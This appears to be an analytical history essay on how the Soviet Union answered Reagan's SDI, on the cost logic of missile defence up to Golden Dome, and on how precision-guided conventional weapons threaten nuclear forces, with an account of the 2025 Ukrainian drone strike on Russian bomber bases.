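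Americans disagreed about what SDI was for. Some conservatives expected a leak-proof shield. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought its best use was as a bargaining chip. Harold Brown, another former defence secretary, doubted that any defence could protect the population as well as deterrence did. Soviet analysts therefore had to assess a programme with no settled design and several possible purposes.

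### Why a defence can look like preparation for attack

A defence that would fail against a full-scale attack may still work against retaliation by a weakened force. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the Soviet Union has 5,000 missile warheads and an American defence can stop 450. If the Soviets strike first with all of them, the defence stops only 9 per cent. If the United States strikes first and destroys 4,500, the same defence can stop 90 per cent of the 500 left for retaliation. The 50 that get through could still destroy many cities, but a Soviet planner could no longer be sure that this prospect would deter Washington.

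American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences. In a March 1984 estimate, they judged that Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack but would value them for "reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". Podvig quotes this passage in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* and notes that Soviet leaders could only draw the same conclusion about SDI. They also saw SDI alongside more accurate American missiles and the coming deployment of other missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets at very short notice.

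Soviet officials also feared that SDI could be used to attack, a fear that Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, thinks historians have neglected. They called SDI's devices "space-strike weapons" because a laser that could destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground. In a letter to Reagan in June 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wrote that such weapons could carry out a disarming first strike "practically instantly". Some of this was diplomacy, but Soviet scientists had raised the same possibility in a 1983 draft report.

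Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, also took the idea seriously, calculating in 1985 that orbiting lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set a city on fire within minutes. Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences told the State Department the following March that space-strike weapons were feasible but much less useful than nuclear weapons, and ineffective against missile silos. American officials concluded that they had no reason to negotiate separate limits on them. Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI had no such purpose, but Gorbachev had already written that neither side would rely on assurances of good intentions.

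The physicists were probably right about the weapons. A beam from orbit has to pass through cloud and air, and the devices were too large to launch easily. But the fear helps explain why Soviet diplomats fought so hard against a defence their own scientists expected to defeat.

### The Soviet copy

Podvig reconstructs Soviet decisions mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the official whose records also corrected American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. Kataev's papers contain little sign of early panic. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, and none of the meetings concerned Reagan's proposal.

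The commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons. The group concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had learned how hard the task was from Terra-3, their own laser programme for missile defence, which the government ended in 1978 because the laser could not destroy warheads.

The Soviet defence industry nevertheless proposed a large programme. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two collections of projects, D-20 for defences on the ground and SK-1000 for defences and anti-satellite weapons in space. This was a symmetric response, meaning that it answered a rival's weapon with the same kind of weapon. It was also cautious, since the leaders committed only to having the technology ready by 1995 in case they needed it.

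Much of the Soviet programme predated SDI. The core of D-20 was a missile defence for Moscow, allowed by the ABM Treaty, that the government had first approved in 1978. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite project, even the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle. Podvig suggests that the industry put these projects under an anti-SDI heading to secure their funding. M. I. Gerasev of the Soviet Institute for the USA and Canada remembered "plenty of zealots who greeted Reagan's SDI with open arms" and who also expected money for their projects. Soviet leaders who worried that missile defences were destabilising had no alternative plan to offer in 1985.

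The alarm sped up an existing project, Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites. Work had begun in 1976 but had produced no hardware by 1984, because no suitable laser existed. The industry then planned a demonstration craft for 1987. After the decision of July 1985, the government ordered a flight for 1986, although this meant launching a mock-up with little working equipment. The mock-up, Skif-DM, was 37 metres long and weighed about 80 tons. It was useful to the industry mainly as proof that the industry could build large military spacecraft.

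By the time Skif-DM was ready, Gorbachev was trying to negotiate a ban on weapons in space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests, including one to track targets by radar and laser. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May the new Energiya rocket worked well, but a guidance fault left Skif-DM facing the wrong way when it fired its engines, and it fell into the Pacific. Work on the next craft had stopped by September.

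### What Moscow believed, and the 1984 test

Gorbachev received much more alarming advice than Velikhov's. According to Yonas, Gorbachev's briefing papers for the 1986 summit said that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences and that the Americans wanted a system that would let through at most 0.1 per cent of attacking missiles. Yonas, who knew how little SDI had achieved, suspects that Soviet weapons builders exaggerated to win funds, and wonders whether American deception contributed.

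The US Army had a plan to deceive the Soviet Union about missile defence through the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four tests of an interceptor designed to destroy its target by colliding with it. The Army had started the project in 1977, long before Reagan's speech. In the fourth test, on 10 June 1984, the interceptor hit a mock warhead above the Pacific at a combined speed of more than four miles a second. The New York Times later reported allegations that the Army had rigged the test with a radar beacon on the target to win money from Congress.

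The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated the alleged rigging and the accuracy of the Pentagon's reports in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994). It found that the 1984 hit was real and that the interceptor had guided itself with its own infrared sensor. Range crews used a beacon to track the target from the ground, but The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army account, quotes the investigators' finding that the interceptor carried no receiver for it.

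The auditors also confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet views of American missile defence. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan or reported that engineers had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect in the successful test. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable because nobody knew how well the sensor would work.

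The Army never staged a false hit, so this plan cannot explain Soviet alarm. The real hit was a considerable achievement, but it was weak evidence for SDI as Reagan had described it. The interceptor hit one expected target on a test range, while a national defence would have to find thousands of warheads that the enemy was trying to hide.

### Cheaper answers

An asymmetric response counters a rival's new weapon with a cheaper measure of a different kind. Soviet engineers had been working on some countermeasures to SDI since at least 1984, but the Politburo did not ask for a coordinated effort until 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit. The Ministry of Defence and the weapons industry presented two programmes to the Defence Council in July 1987.

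| Programme | Approved | Type of response | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Symmetric | Missile defences on the ground, including Moscow's |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Symmetric | Defences and anti-satellite weapons in space |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | August 1987 | Asymmetric | Missiles better able to survive an attack and get past a defence |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R") | 1987 | Asymmetric | Mainly attacks on the defence's satellites |

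Each countermeasure exploited a weakness in one part of the defence. New engines would shorten the boost phase, giving American weapons less time to fire. Rotating the missile or giving it a heat-absorbing coating would keep a laser from burning through one spot. In midcourse, light decoys would follow the same path as real warheads, because there is no air in space to slow them. Gliding warheads would avoid most of this phase by flying within the atmosphere.

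The most unusual proposal was a "modular" missile with several small second stages in place of one. The largest Soviet missile, the R-36M2, would have had eight, so a boost-phase defence would have faced eight rockets instead of one once the first stage burned out. Soviet designers estimated that the change would reduce the payload only slightly.

Other engineers worked on ways to attack the satellites, which follow predictable orbits and cannot be sheltered in silos. One project from 1985, Naryad-V, would have launched interceptors on existing SS-19 ballistic missiles from their silos, and planners at one point discussed as many as a hundred. An attacker might need to destroy only enough satellites to open a gap in the defence over the missile fields.

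Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, set two conditions for SDI in a speech in February 1985. The defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the extra offence the other side would need to overcome the addition. A rival has some reason to stop building missiles if extra defence is cheaper than extra offence, but will build more if offence is cheaper.

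Boost-phase defences have trouble with the cost test because satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are within reach of the Soviet missile fields at any moment. Suppose, using invented figures, that one satellite in a hundred is within reach, and that each carries one interceptor and costs $20 million. To stop one more missile, the defender must add 100 satellites at a cost of $2 billion. If the missile costs $100 million, the defender pays 20 times as much as the attacker. The defence would pass the test only if each satellite cost less than $1 million.

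If Soviet engineers halve the boost phase for an extra $10 million per missile, an interceptor can fly only half as far in the time available, so it covers a quarter of the area. The defender then needs about 400 satellites for each missile, at a cost of $8 billion.

Soviet planners estimated that the whole of Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. Podvig (2013) claims more broadly that countermeasures would have cost at most 5 per cent as much as the Soviet Union's own version of SDI. The SK-1000 comparison is misleading because that programme included the shuttle and the space station. Podvig also warns that estimates of Soviet military costs are very unreliable. None of these comparisons is quite Nitze's test, because they are between Soviet programmes rather than between a Soviet countermeasure and an American defence. Even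 so, the difference in cost is so large that moderate errors would not reverse it.

The Soviet Union did not carry out any of the Protivodeystviye measures at the time. They were plans for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Soviet missile builders were in the middle of a modernisation that had begun around 1983, and any new features would have had to wait for the next generation in the mid-1990s. Velikhov's group expected no American beam weapons before 2000, so Moscow could wait.

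The industry defended its projects even after the danger had receded. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end IS-MU, an upgraded anti-satellite system, to strengthen its position in arms talks. The industry argued successfully that the country would need it against American defence satellites or as a bargaining chip. IS-MU entered service in April 1991, and Russia retired it in August 1993.

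### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

Supporters of SDI argue that it confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Yonas quotes, wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". The best evidence for this view comes from October 1986, when Gorbachev told colleagues before leaving for the Reykjavik summit with Reagan that the Soviet Union lacked the strength for another stage of the arms race and would lose it.

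At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in Soviet missiles, and both leaders said they would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. But he insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan wanted to continue the testing that he believed the ABM Treaty allowed. "It's laboratory or goodbye," Gorbachev said, and the summit ended without an agreement. Gorbachev presumably feared SDI, since he was willing to give up so much to stop it.

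Podvig gives a different reason for the demand. In his view, Gorbachev wanted to reduce nuclear forces anyway, but the Soviet defence industry insisted that cuts were impossible while SDI continued, and used SDI to justify its own space weapons. A limit on the American programme would have helped him restrain the Soviet one. The documents contain no sign that Moscow ever considered giving up strategic missiles in return for an end to SDI. It was prepared to postpone the cuts until Washington changed its mind.

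Podvig's evidence about money is stronger. The most expensive Soviet projects predated SDI, and most of the new ones never got beyond paper studies. Soviet officials rarely discussed the cost of military programmes until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but there is no evidence that the response to SDI added much to it. Velikhov rejected the idea that SDI had caused the Soviet collapse, and Roald Sagdeev, another physicist who advised Gorbachev, called it "nonsense".

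The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, at first seems to fit either account. Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for the treaty, and he and Reagan signed it at their summit in Washington that December. Admirers of SDI can say that Gorbachev gave in, but at the summit he told Reagan to go ahead and deploy a defence if he wanted one, adding, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." By then Gorbachev had detailed plans for countermeasures, which Podvig thinks gave Soviet leaders the confidence to proceed.

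The dates do not quite fit Podvig's explanation, because Gorbachev changed his position on the treaty several months before the Defence Council saw the finished plans. But a staff paper of January 1987 had already described many of the countermeasures, so he may have known roughly what was possible. Other accounts credit Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, who returned from internal exile in December 1986 and criticised the link between SDI and arms cuts at a Moscow forum in February. Westwick doubts that one man's speech could have had such an effect, and points out that Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989. By then the Americans had reduced their commitment to SDI and turned from beams to small rocket interceptors, which posed no threat to targets on the ground.

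Yonas, who had more reason than most to claim a victory for SDI, concludes that the Cold War was ending on its own and that SDI stood in the way of an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. He suspects that Gorbachev's demand at Reykjavik was aimed partly at his own industry's planned launch of Skif-DM. Gorbachev's later decision to let the launch proceed is some evidence against this guess. Even without SDI, the two leaders probably could not have abolished nuclear weapons, since neither had his own government's support for the idea.

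SDI clearly gave Reagan influence at the summits, because Gorbachev kept asking for limits on the programme that only Reagan could grant. The evidence that it forced the Soviet Union to retreat is much weaker. Gorbachev made his most important concession on SDI when he had become less afraid of it, and the United States did not have to limit the programme in return.

### From Albatros to Avangard

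One Soviet countermeasure outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union. In February 1987 the government approved Albatros, an intercontinental missile with a gliding warhead. Its designer, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, was the only Soviet missile bureau without an ICBM in development, and Podvig notes that the project was its way to get one. The government cancelled the missile in September 1989, but the bureau kept the glider and flew it twice in 1990.

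An ordinary warhead follows a high arc through space, and a defender who has tracked part of the arc can predict the rest. A glider flies lower, so ground radars detect it later, and because it can turn, the defender cannot calculate in advance where to intercept it.

Russia resumed tests of the glider in February 2004, less than two years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and presented the weapon as part of its answer to new American defences. President Putin announced the finished weapon, Avangard, in March 2018, and the first regiment went on duty in December 2019. Avangard is carried by old SS-19 missiles, the type that would also have carried the Naryad-V interceptors.

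Russia could already get past existing American defences without Avangard. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, but even a moderate attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Avangard makes more sense as insurance against a larger defence that the United States might build later. The project began as an answer to SDI, but when it entered service almost 33 years after its approval, the United States had still not built such a defence.

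### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, soon called Golden Dome, to protect the country from attacks by both major and smaller powers. Like SDI, it includes interceptors in space. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a more modest first stage, in which the Pentagon would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

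Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The figures are for different systems. The CBO priced a defence that would do what Trump's order demanded, and called its design "one illustrative approach", as Hussein (2026) reported. Guetlein replied that the CBO was not estimating what he was building. But the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its plans, so outsiders cannot check his figure.

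Most of the difference comes from the space-based interceptors. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, at $22 million each, to engage ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time. That is 780 satellites, or about $17 billion, per missile, and the satellites would last only five years. This average is far above the price of any ICBM, though it is not the cost of stopping one more missile. On these figures the defence would fail Nitze's cost test against Russia or China, which can build more missiles. The test matters less against North Korea, which has far fewer resources.

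Guetlein told lawmakers, "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. This condition is easier to meet than Nitze's, since the United States might be able to afford a defence that a rival could defeat at lower cost.

The interceptors are still at an early stage. Twelve companies are competing for up to $3.2 billion in prototype awards, and Guetlein announced in August 2026 that all had passed the first ground tests. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest for the control software because of weak results in that round (The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*). Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

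Money is a more immediate problem. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026 (El Cronista, *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*). Trump asked for about $17 billion more through a special budget bill that his party could pass without Democratic votes. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the request in a draft bill and objected that relying on special budget bills "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Democrats, many of whom doubt that the country needs the system, take control of Congress in January 2027.

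In a joint statement in May 2025, before the United States had chosen a design, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising and accused Washington of preparing to fight in space. The CBO expects that even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. That may reassure Moscow and Beijing if they strike first, but a partial defence is most useful against retaliation already weakened by an American first strike. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its nuclear force is smaller. Its growing stockpile and the glide vehicle it tested in 2021 would help it overcome such a defence, but it began work on both before Trump announced Golden Dome.

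## Precision-guided munitions: conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

MIRVs put missile silos at risk from other nuclear weapons, and Soviet planners feared that SDI might stop the missiles that survived. Precision-guided munitions added a conventional threat to nuclear forces. A sufficiently accurate conventional weapon can destroy a parked bomber, a radar or a command post that planners once expected to attack with nuclear weapons. A government that could lose its nuclear forces, or its means of commanding them, to a conventional attack may rely more on using nuclear weapons early. Guided weapons had sunk ships in 1943, but many governments grasped their importance only after watching the Gulf War of 1991.

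### Accuracy in place of explosive power

Blast distance grows only with the cube root of yield, so a weapon that lands twice as close needs only an eighth of the explosive to have the same chance of destroying a small target. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) reports that American F-105 pilots who dive-bombed heavily defended targets in Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 had a circular error probable of about 500 feet. Laser-guided bombs, which steer towards the reflection of a laser beam pointed at the target, reduced this to 10 to 15 feet.

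By the cube-root rule, a bomb 40 times as accurate needs only 1/64,000 of the explosive. A bomb with 200 kilograms of high explosive could therefore destroy the same target as a less accurate one of about 13 kilotons, slightly less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The rule is rough at the short distances involved, and it applies to a single small target, not to a city or an army spread over many kilometres.

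An accurate weapon also needs equally accurate information about its target. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the building in Belgrade its crew had been ordered to attack, but the building was the Chinese embassy. Watts therefore studies guided weapons together with the sensors and communications that find their targets, which he calls battle networks. Some targets are hard to destroy even when the attacker knows exactly where they are. A penetrating bomb has to land within about 3 to 4 metres of the aim point to reliably break open a hardened aircraft shelter, and some bunkers are too deep for any conventional bomb.

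A conventional attack on nuclear forces lowers p, the chance of retaliation, without the use of a nuclear weapon. Leaders might find such an attack easier to order, since it would kill far fewer civilians and leave the first use of nuclear weapons to the other side. Watts also judges that guided weapons favour the attacker, because only one or two have to get past the defences to destroy a target. If both sides have them, each has a reason to strike the other's airfields first.

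The threatened government can hide and disperse its forces, which makes a first strike less attractive but takes time and money. It can also threaten to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. That threat costs little money, but leaders have to prepare to act early, perhaps on poor information, to make it credible.

An attacker may threaten nuclear forces without meaning to. Many radars, communication links and air bases serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on them intended to open a path for bombers can look like the start of an attempt to destroy the victim's nuclear forces. The political scientist Barry Posen described this danger for a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991).

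### A long delay

German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided glide bombs in September 1943. For decades afterwards, most guided weapons were unreliable. In Vietnam, American crews fired more than 600 Sparrow air-to-air missiles, which still used vacuum tubes, and fewer than one in ten destroyed its target.

Laser-guided bombs did much better. Of more than 10,500 that American aircraft dropped in South-East Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, about 48 per cent were direct hits. In May 1972 the bombs brought down two important bridges in North Vietnam, including one at Thanh Hoa that had survived years of attacks. RAND analysts called the results "spectacularly good". But American crews had only six of the targeting pods that let them use the bombs with reasonable safety in heavily defended areas.

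The US Air Force then waited almost two decades before it made guided weapons central to its bombing plans. Watts blames its pilots' habits more than the technology. General John Vogt, who had commanded the 1972 air campaign, moved to Europe and stressed that lasers did not work through cloud or, at that time, in the dark. This was a real limitation, but Vogt showed little interest in overcoming it. Squadrons also respected pilots for their skill at dive-bombing, which guided bombs made less valuable. American submariners, by contrast, adopted guided torpedoes soon after 1945, because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submerged submarine.

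The F-16 fighter gave the Air Force another reason to wait. Its computer helped pilots drop cheap unguided bombs so accurately on practice ranges that guided ones seemed unnecessary. In a 45-degree dive, a typical error made a bomb released at 3,500 feet miss by about 25 feet. Over Iraq in 1991, pilots often released bombs at 18,000 feet to stay out of reach of anti-aircraft guns, and from that height the same error produced a miss of 127 feet.

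### The reconnaissance-strike complex

In the mid-1970s Albert Wohlstetter, who had earlier criticised American planners for leaving their bombers unprotected, worked on a Pentagon study of whether future conventional weapons with "near zero miss" could replace nuclear ones for some purposes. NATO expected to use nuclear weapons if Soviet tank armies broke through in Germany, and accurate conventional weapons might make that unnecessary. American advocates of these weapons hoped to reduce their dependence on nuclear weapons, but the same weapons could lead an opponent to rely more heavily on its nuclear forces.

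William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, set up the Assault Breaker programme in 1978 to test the idea. Wide-area sensors would find Soviet tank columns far behind the front. A missile would then fly there and release small guided munitions to home in on individual vehicles. By the early 1980s, tests at White Sands in New Mexico had shown that the main parts could work, but NATO never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system.

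Soviet officers called the combination of sensors, automated command and accurate weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon office that compared American and foreign military strength, recalled that they were discussing the threat in a classified journal by the late 1970s, before the Americans had published any test results. The Soviets also ran exercises in which NATO already had such weapons. According to CSBA, a Washington think tank, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, said publicly in 1984 that the new technology could increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold, "bringing them closer, so to speak, to weapons of mass destruction".

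Dima Adamsky, a scholar of military innovation, asked why the Soviet Union understood the technology sooner than the United States despite lagging in its development. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), he attributes this partly to a Soviet habit of seeing the history of war as a series of revolutions, so that officers who expected another were looking for signs of it. In *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter of his book, he finds that the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept the Soviet view.

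The Soviets also had a more immediate reason to pay attention, because Assault Breaker was aimed at them. Their forces had to spread out to survive a nuclear attack but concentrate to break through NATO's defences, as Adamsky explains in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*. They planned to do both by advancing in successive waves, and the American missiles were meant to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. Soviet planners would probably have studied such a threat closely whatever their theory of history. Culture does more to explain why they drew such broad conclusions when American pilots who had used the bombs successfully did not.

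Soviet analysts who understood the general trend could still misjudge individual weapons. In the late 1970s the General Staff rated the M60A2, an American tank that fired guided missiles, well above every other American or Soviet tank. At the time, the US Army found the missile system so unreliable that it soon withdrew the tank from Europe. Adamsky adds that the Soviet Union never put its own ideas about the new kind of war into practice.

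Soviet concern also influenced American policy. In CSBA's *The Military-Technical Revolution*, which reprints a Pentagon assessment from 1992, Marshall recalls that his office decided "it would be useful to intensify those concerns" by investing further in the weapons that worried Moscow. Khrushchev had a similar aim when he boasted about his missiles, but the United States was actually developing much of what its rival feared.

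### The Gulf War and its audit

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 17 January 1991 a US-led coalition began a 43-day air campaign, with a major ground offensive only in the last 100 hours. Television audiences saw film of bombs entering the chosen window or air shaft. General Chuck Horner, who ran the air campaign, had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and attack them with laser-guided bombs, whereas Vogt had had six targeting pods.

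Most of the bombs were still unguided. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), an audit for Congress, found that guided weapons made up 8 per cent of the munitions by weight but 84 per cent by cost. A ton of guided weapons cost about 60 times as much as a ton of unguided ones.

The auditors also checked the Pentagon's and manufacturers' claims against the records of the war. Their main findings appear in GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a fuller version that the government released after declassifying most of the evidence.

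| Claim | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| The F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets with 80 per cent of its bombs | Between 41 and 60 per cent |
| Laser-guided weapons needed one bomb for each target | On average 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed |
| 98 per cent of Tomahawk cruise missile launches succeeded | The figure did not show how effective the missiles were |
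| Sensors worked in all or most weather | Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity made them much less useful |

The Pentagon objected that the auditors had ignored how difficult the missions were. According to The Spokesman-Review, Frederick Frostic, a defence official, argued that the more complex weapons could not be compared with older ones because they had faced the toughest defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that readers would conclude that stealth and guided bombs had performed no better than older and cheaper systems. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but the objection has some merit.

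The average of 55 tons is especially easy to misread, since one target could be a whole installation with many separate aim points, and crews sometimes attacked it again because nobody had told them it was already destroyed. The auditors could not separate the results of guided bombs from those of unguided ones, but they still disproved the claim that one bomb was enough for one target. They did not show that guided weapons were a disappointment. An aircraft that hit with half its bombs was still far more accurate than the F-105s over Vietnam, and GAO acknowledged that the performance of some advanced systems may have been unprecedented.

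The attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites are better evidence of whether bombing can disarm a country. Wartime assessments counted 16 of 21 such sites as destroyed. After the war, UN inspectors visited more than 60 places in connection with Iraq's chemical weapons alone, and American intelligence had not known of all the relevant sites. Planners who searched only for the targets on their list could therefore have wrongly thought they had nearly finished.

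Later weapons fixed some of the faults the auditors had found. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb, works through cloud. It was first used in war against Serbia in 1999, when American B-2 bombers dropped 652 of the 2,000-pound version. Later analysis estimated their circular error probable at about 4 metres. A complete weapon cost less than $33,000, compared with almost $2 million for a Tomahawk.

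### How China and Russia responded

Few countries could copy what the United States had done in 1991. Watts notes that navigation satellites alone were too expensive for other countries to maintain at the same quality in the years after the Cold War. In his view, this left America's opponents with two main options, to acquire nuclear weapons or to fight as insurgents and terrorists. He thought in 2007 that only China might have the money to compete with similar weapons, and only in the longer term.

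China chose to compete, and in January 1993 its leaders adopted new strategic guidelines under which the armed forces would prepare to win "local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions". In *Active Defense* (2019), M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, argues that although the Gulf War convinced Chinese officers that the conduct of war had changed, they could revise strategy only after the Communist Party had overcome the divisions that followed the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. His account explains the two-year delay after the Gulf War better than the war alone does. China's strategy had already begun to change in the 1980s, when the country stopped preparing mainly for a total war with the Soviet Union.

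The guidelines led China to build up its conventional forces, and it kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But its missile force, which had handled only nuclear weapons, also took on conventional missiles in the 1990s. The DF-26, a later missile, can carry either kind of warhead. An American attack on China's conventional missiles could therefore destroy nuclear ones by mistake. In 2015 Fiona Cunningham and Fravel found that some Chinese strategists were content to leave unclear whether the pledge would hold after a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces.

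Russia came to rely more on nuclear weapons. In November 1993 it dropped the Soviet pledge of no first use, and its 2000 military doctrine allowed it to use nuclear weapons against large-scale conventional aggression in situations critical to national security. In summer 1999, soon after NATO's air campaign against Serbia, Russian forces rehearsed a war with a Western enemy. In the exercise's scenario their conventional defences failed, and bombers then simulated nuclear strikes.

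Guided weapons were only part of the reason Russia came to depend more on nuclear weapons. Its army had shrunk, had ageing equipment, and had just fought badly in Chechnya, so its dependence would have grown even if NATO had dropped only unguided bombs. That dependence also varied over time. Russia's 2010 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the very existence of the state, which was a stricter condition than before. By 2015 Russia had guided cruise missiles of its own, which it fired at targets in Syria.

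In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Russia again loosened its condition for using nuclear weapons, this time to cover a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The new text also mentions a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the Russian border. A published doctrine is partly a message to opponents and does not prove what Russian leaders would do. China had watched the same American wars as Russia, but its economy was growing, and it put more of its effort into conventional weapons than Russia did.

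### Could accurate weapons disarm a nuclear power?

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear forces have become much easier to destroy. Governments have traditionally protected these forces by hardening or hiding them. Lieber and Press think that more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and that better sensors have made the forces harder to hide. They calculate that the chance of one American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo rose from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent in 2017.

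That figure is for nuclear warheads, whereas a conventional warhead has to hit the silo's cover almost exactly. With a circular error probable of 4 metres, the kill-probability formula used for MIRVs gives about a one-in-three chance of landing within 3 metres of the centre, and the warhead must then get through thick steel and concrete. Bombers in the open, radars, aerials and submarines in port are much easier targets for conventional weapons. The threat to command systems may be the most serious, because they have fewer parts than the missile force and many of those parts cannot move.

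Against mobile missiles, conventional weapons depend much more than nuclear weapons on current information about the target's location. Suppose that a satellite detects a missile launcher leaving its base, and that a weapon can reach the area 30 minutes later. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the base, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a nuclear warhead destroys a launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads to cover the area. If a conventional warhead destroys it within 50 metres, the attacker would need about 160,000. These figures are invented, and an attacker who knows the roads could manage with far fewer warheads. The problem largely disappears if a drone can track the launcher continuously and correct the weapon's course.

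Coalition aircraft searched for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers throughout the 1991 Gulf War, in open desert and with little opposition from the Iraqi air force. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study, found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and software, including AI, can search their images faster. But decoys alone worked quite well for Iraq, and Russia and China can also shoot down drones, jam radars and hide launchers in tunnels.

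Submarines at sea are even harder to find, because radar and light do not travel far through water. An attacker has to detect them mainly by sound, and the noise of the ocean can hide a quiet submarine. Submarines are easier to find if they are noisy or have to pass through narrow waters that the enemy watches.

Lieber and Press's argument is therefore most convincing for a small, land-based arsenal in a country with weak air defences, such as North Korea's. It is much less convincing for Russia, which would probably keep enough warheads at sea and on road-mobile launchers to destroy many cities. Governments may still be afraid, because they cannot test their forces against a real attack and do not know everything the other side can see. Watts pointed out that, as of 2006, the United States had never tried to win a conventional war against a country with nuclear weapons.

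### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries stopped near air bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and operators flew the drones at parked aircraft. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. None of the technology was new, but Ukraine surprised Russia by launching cheap drones from inside the country, where air defences designed to stop aircraft and missiles from abroad were of little use.

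The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. These bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Analysts who studied satellite photographs and video confirmed the loss of about a dozen. Even the lower figures were serious for Russia, because it no longer manufactures either type of bomber.

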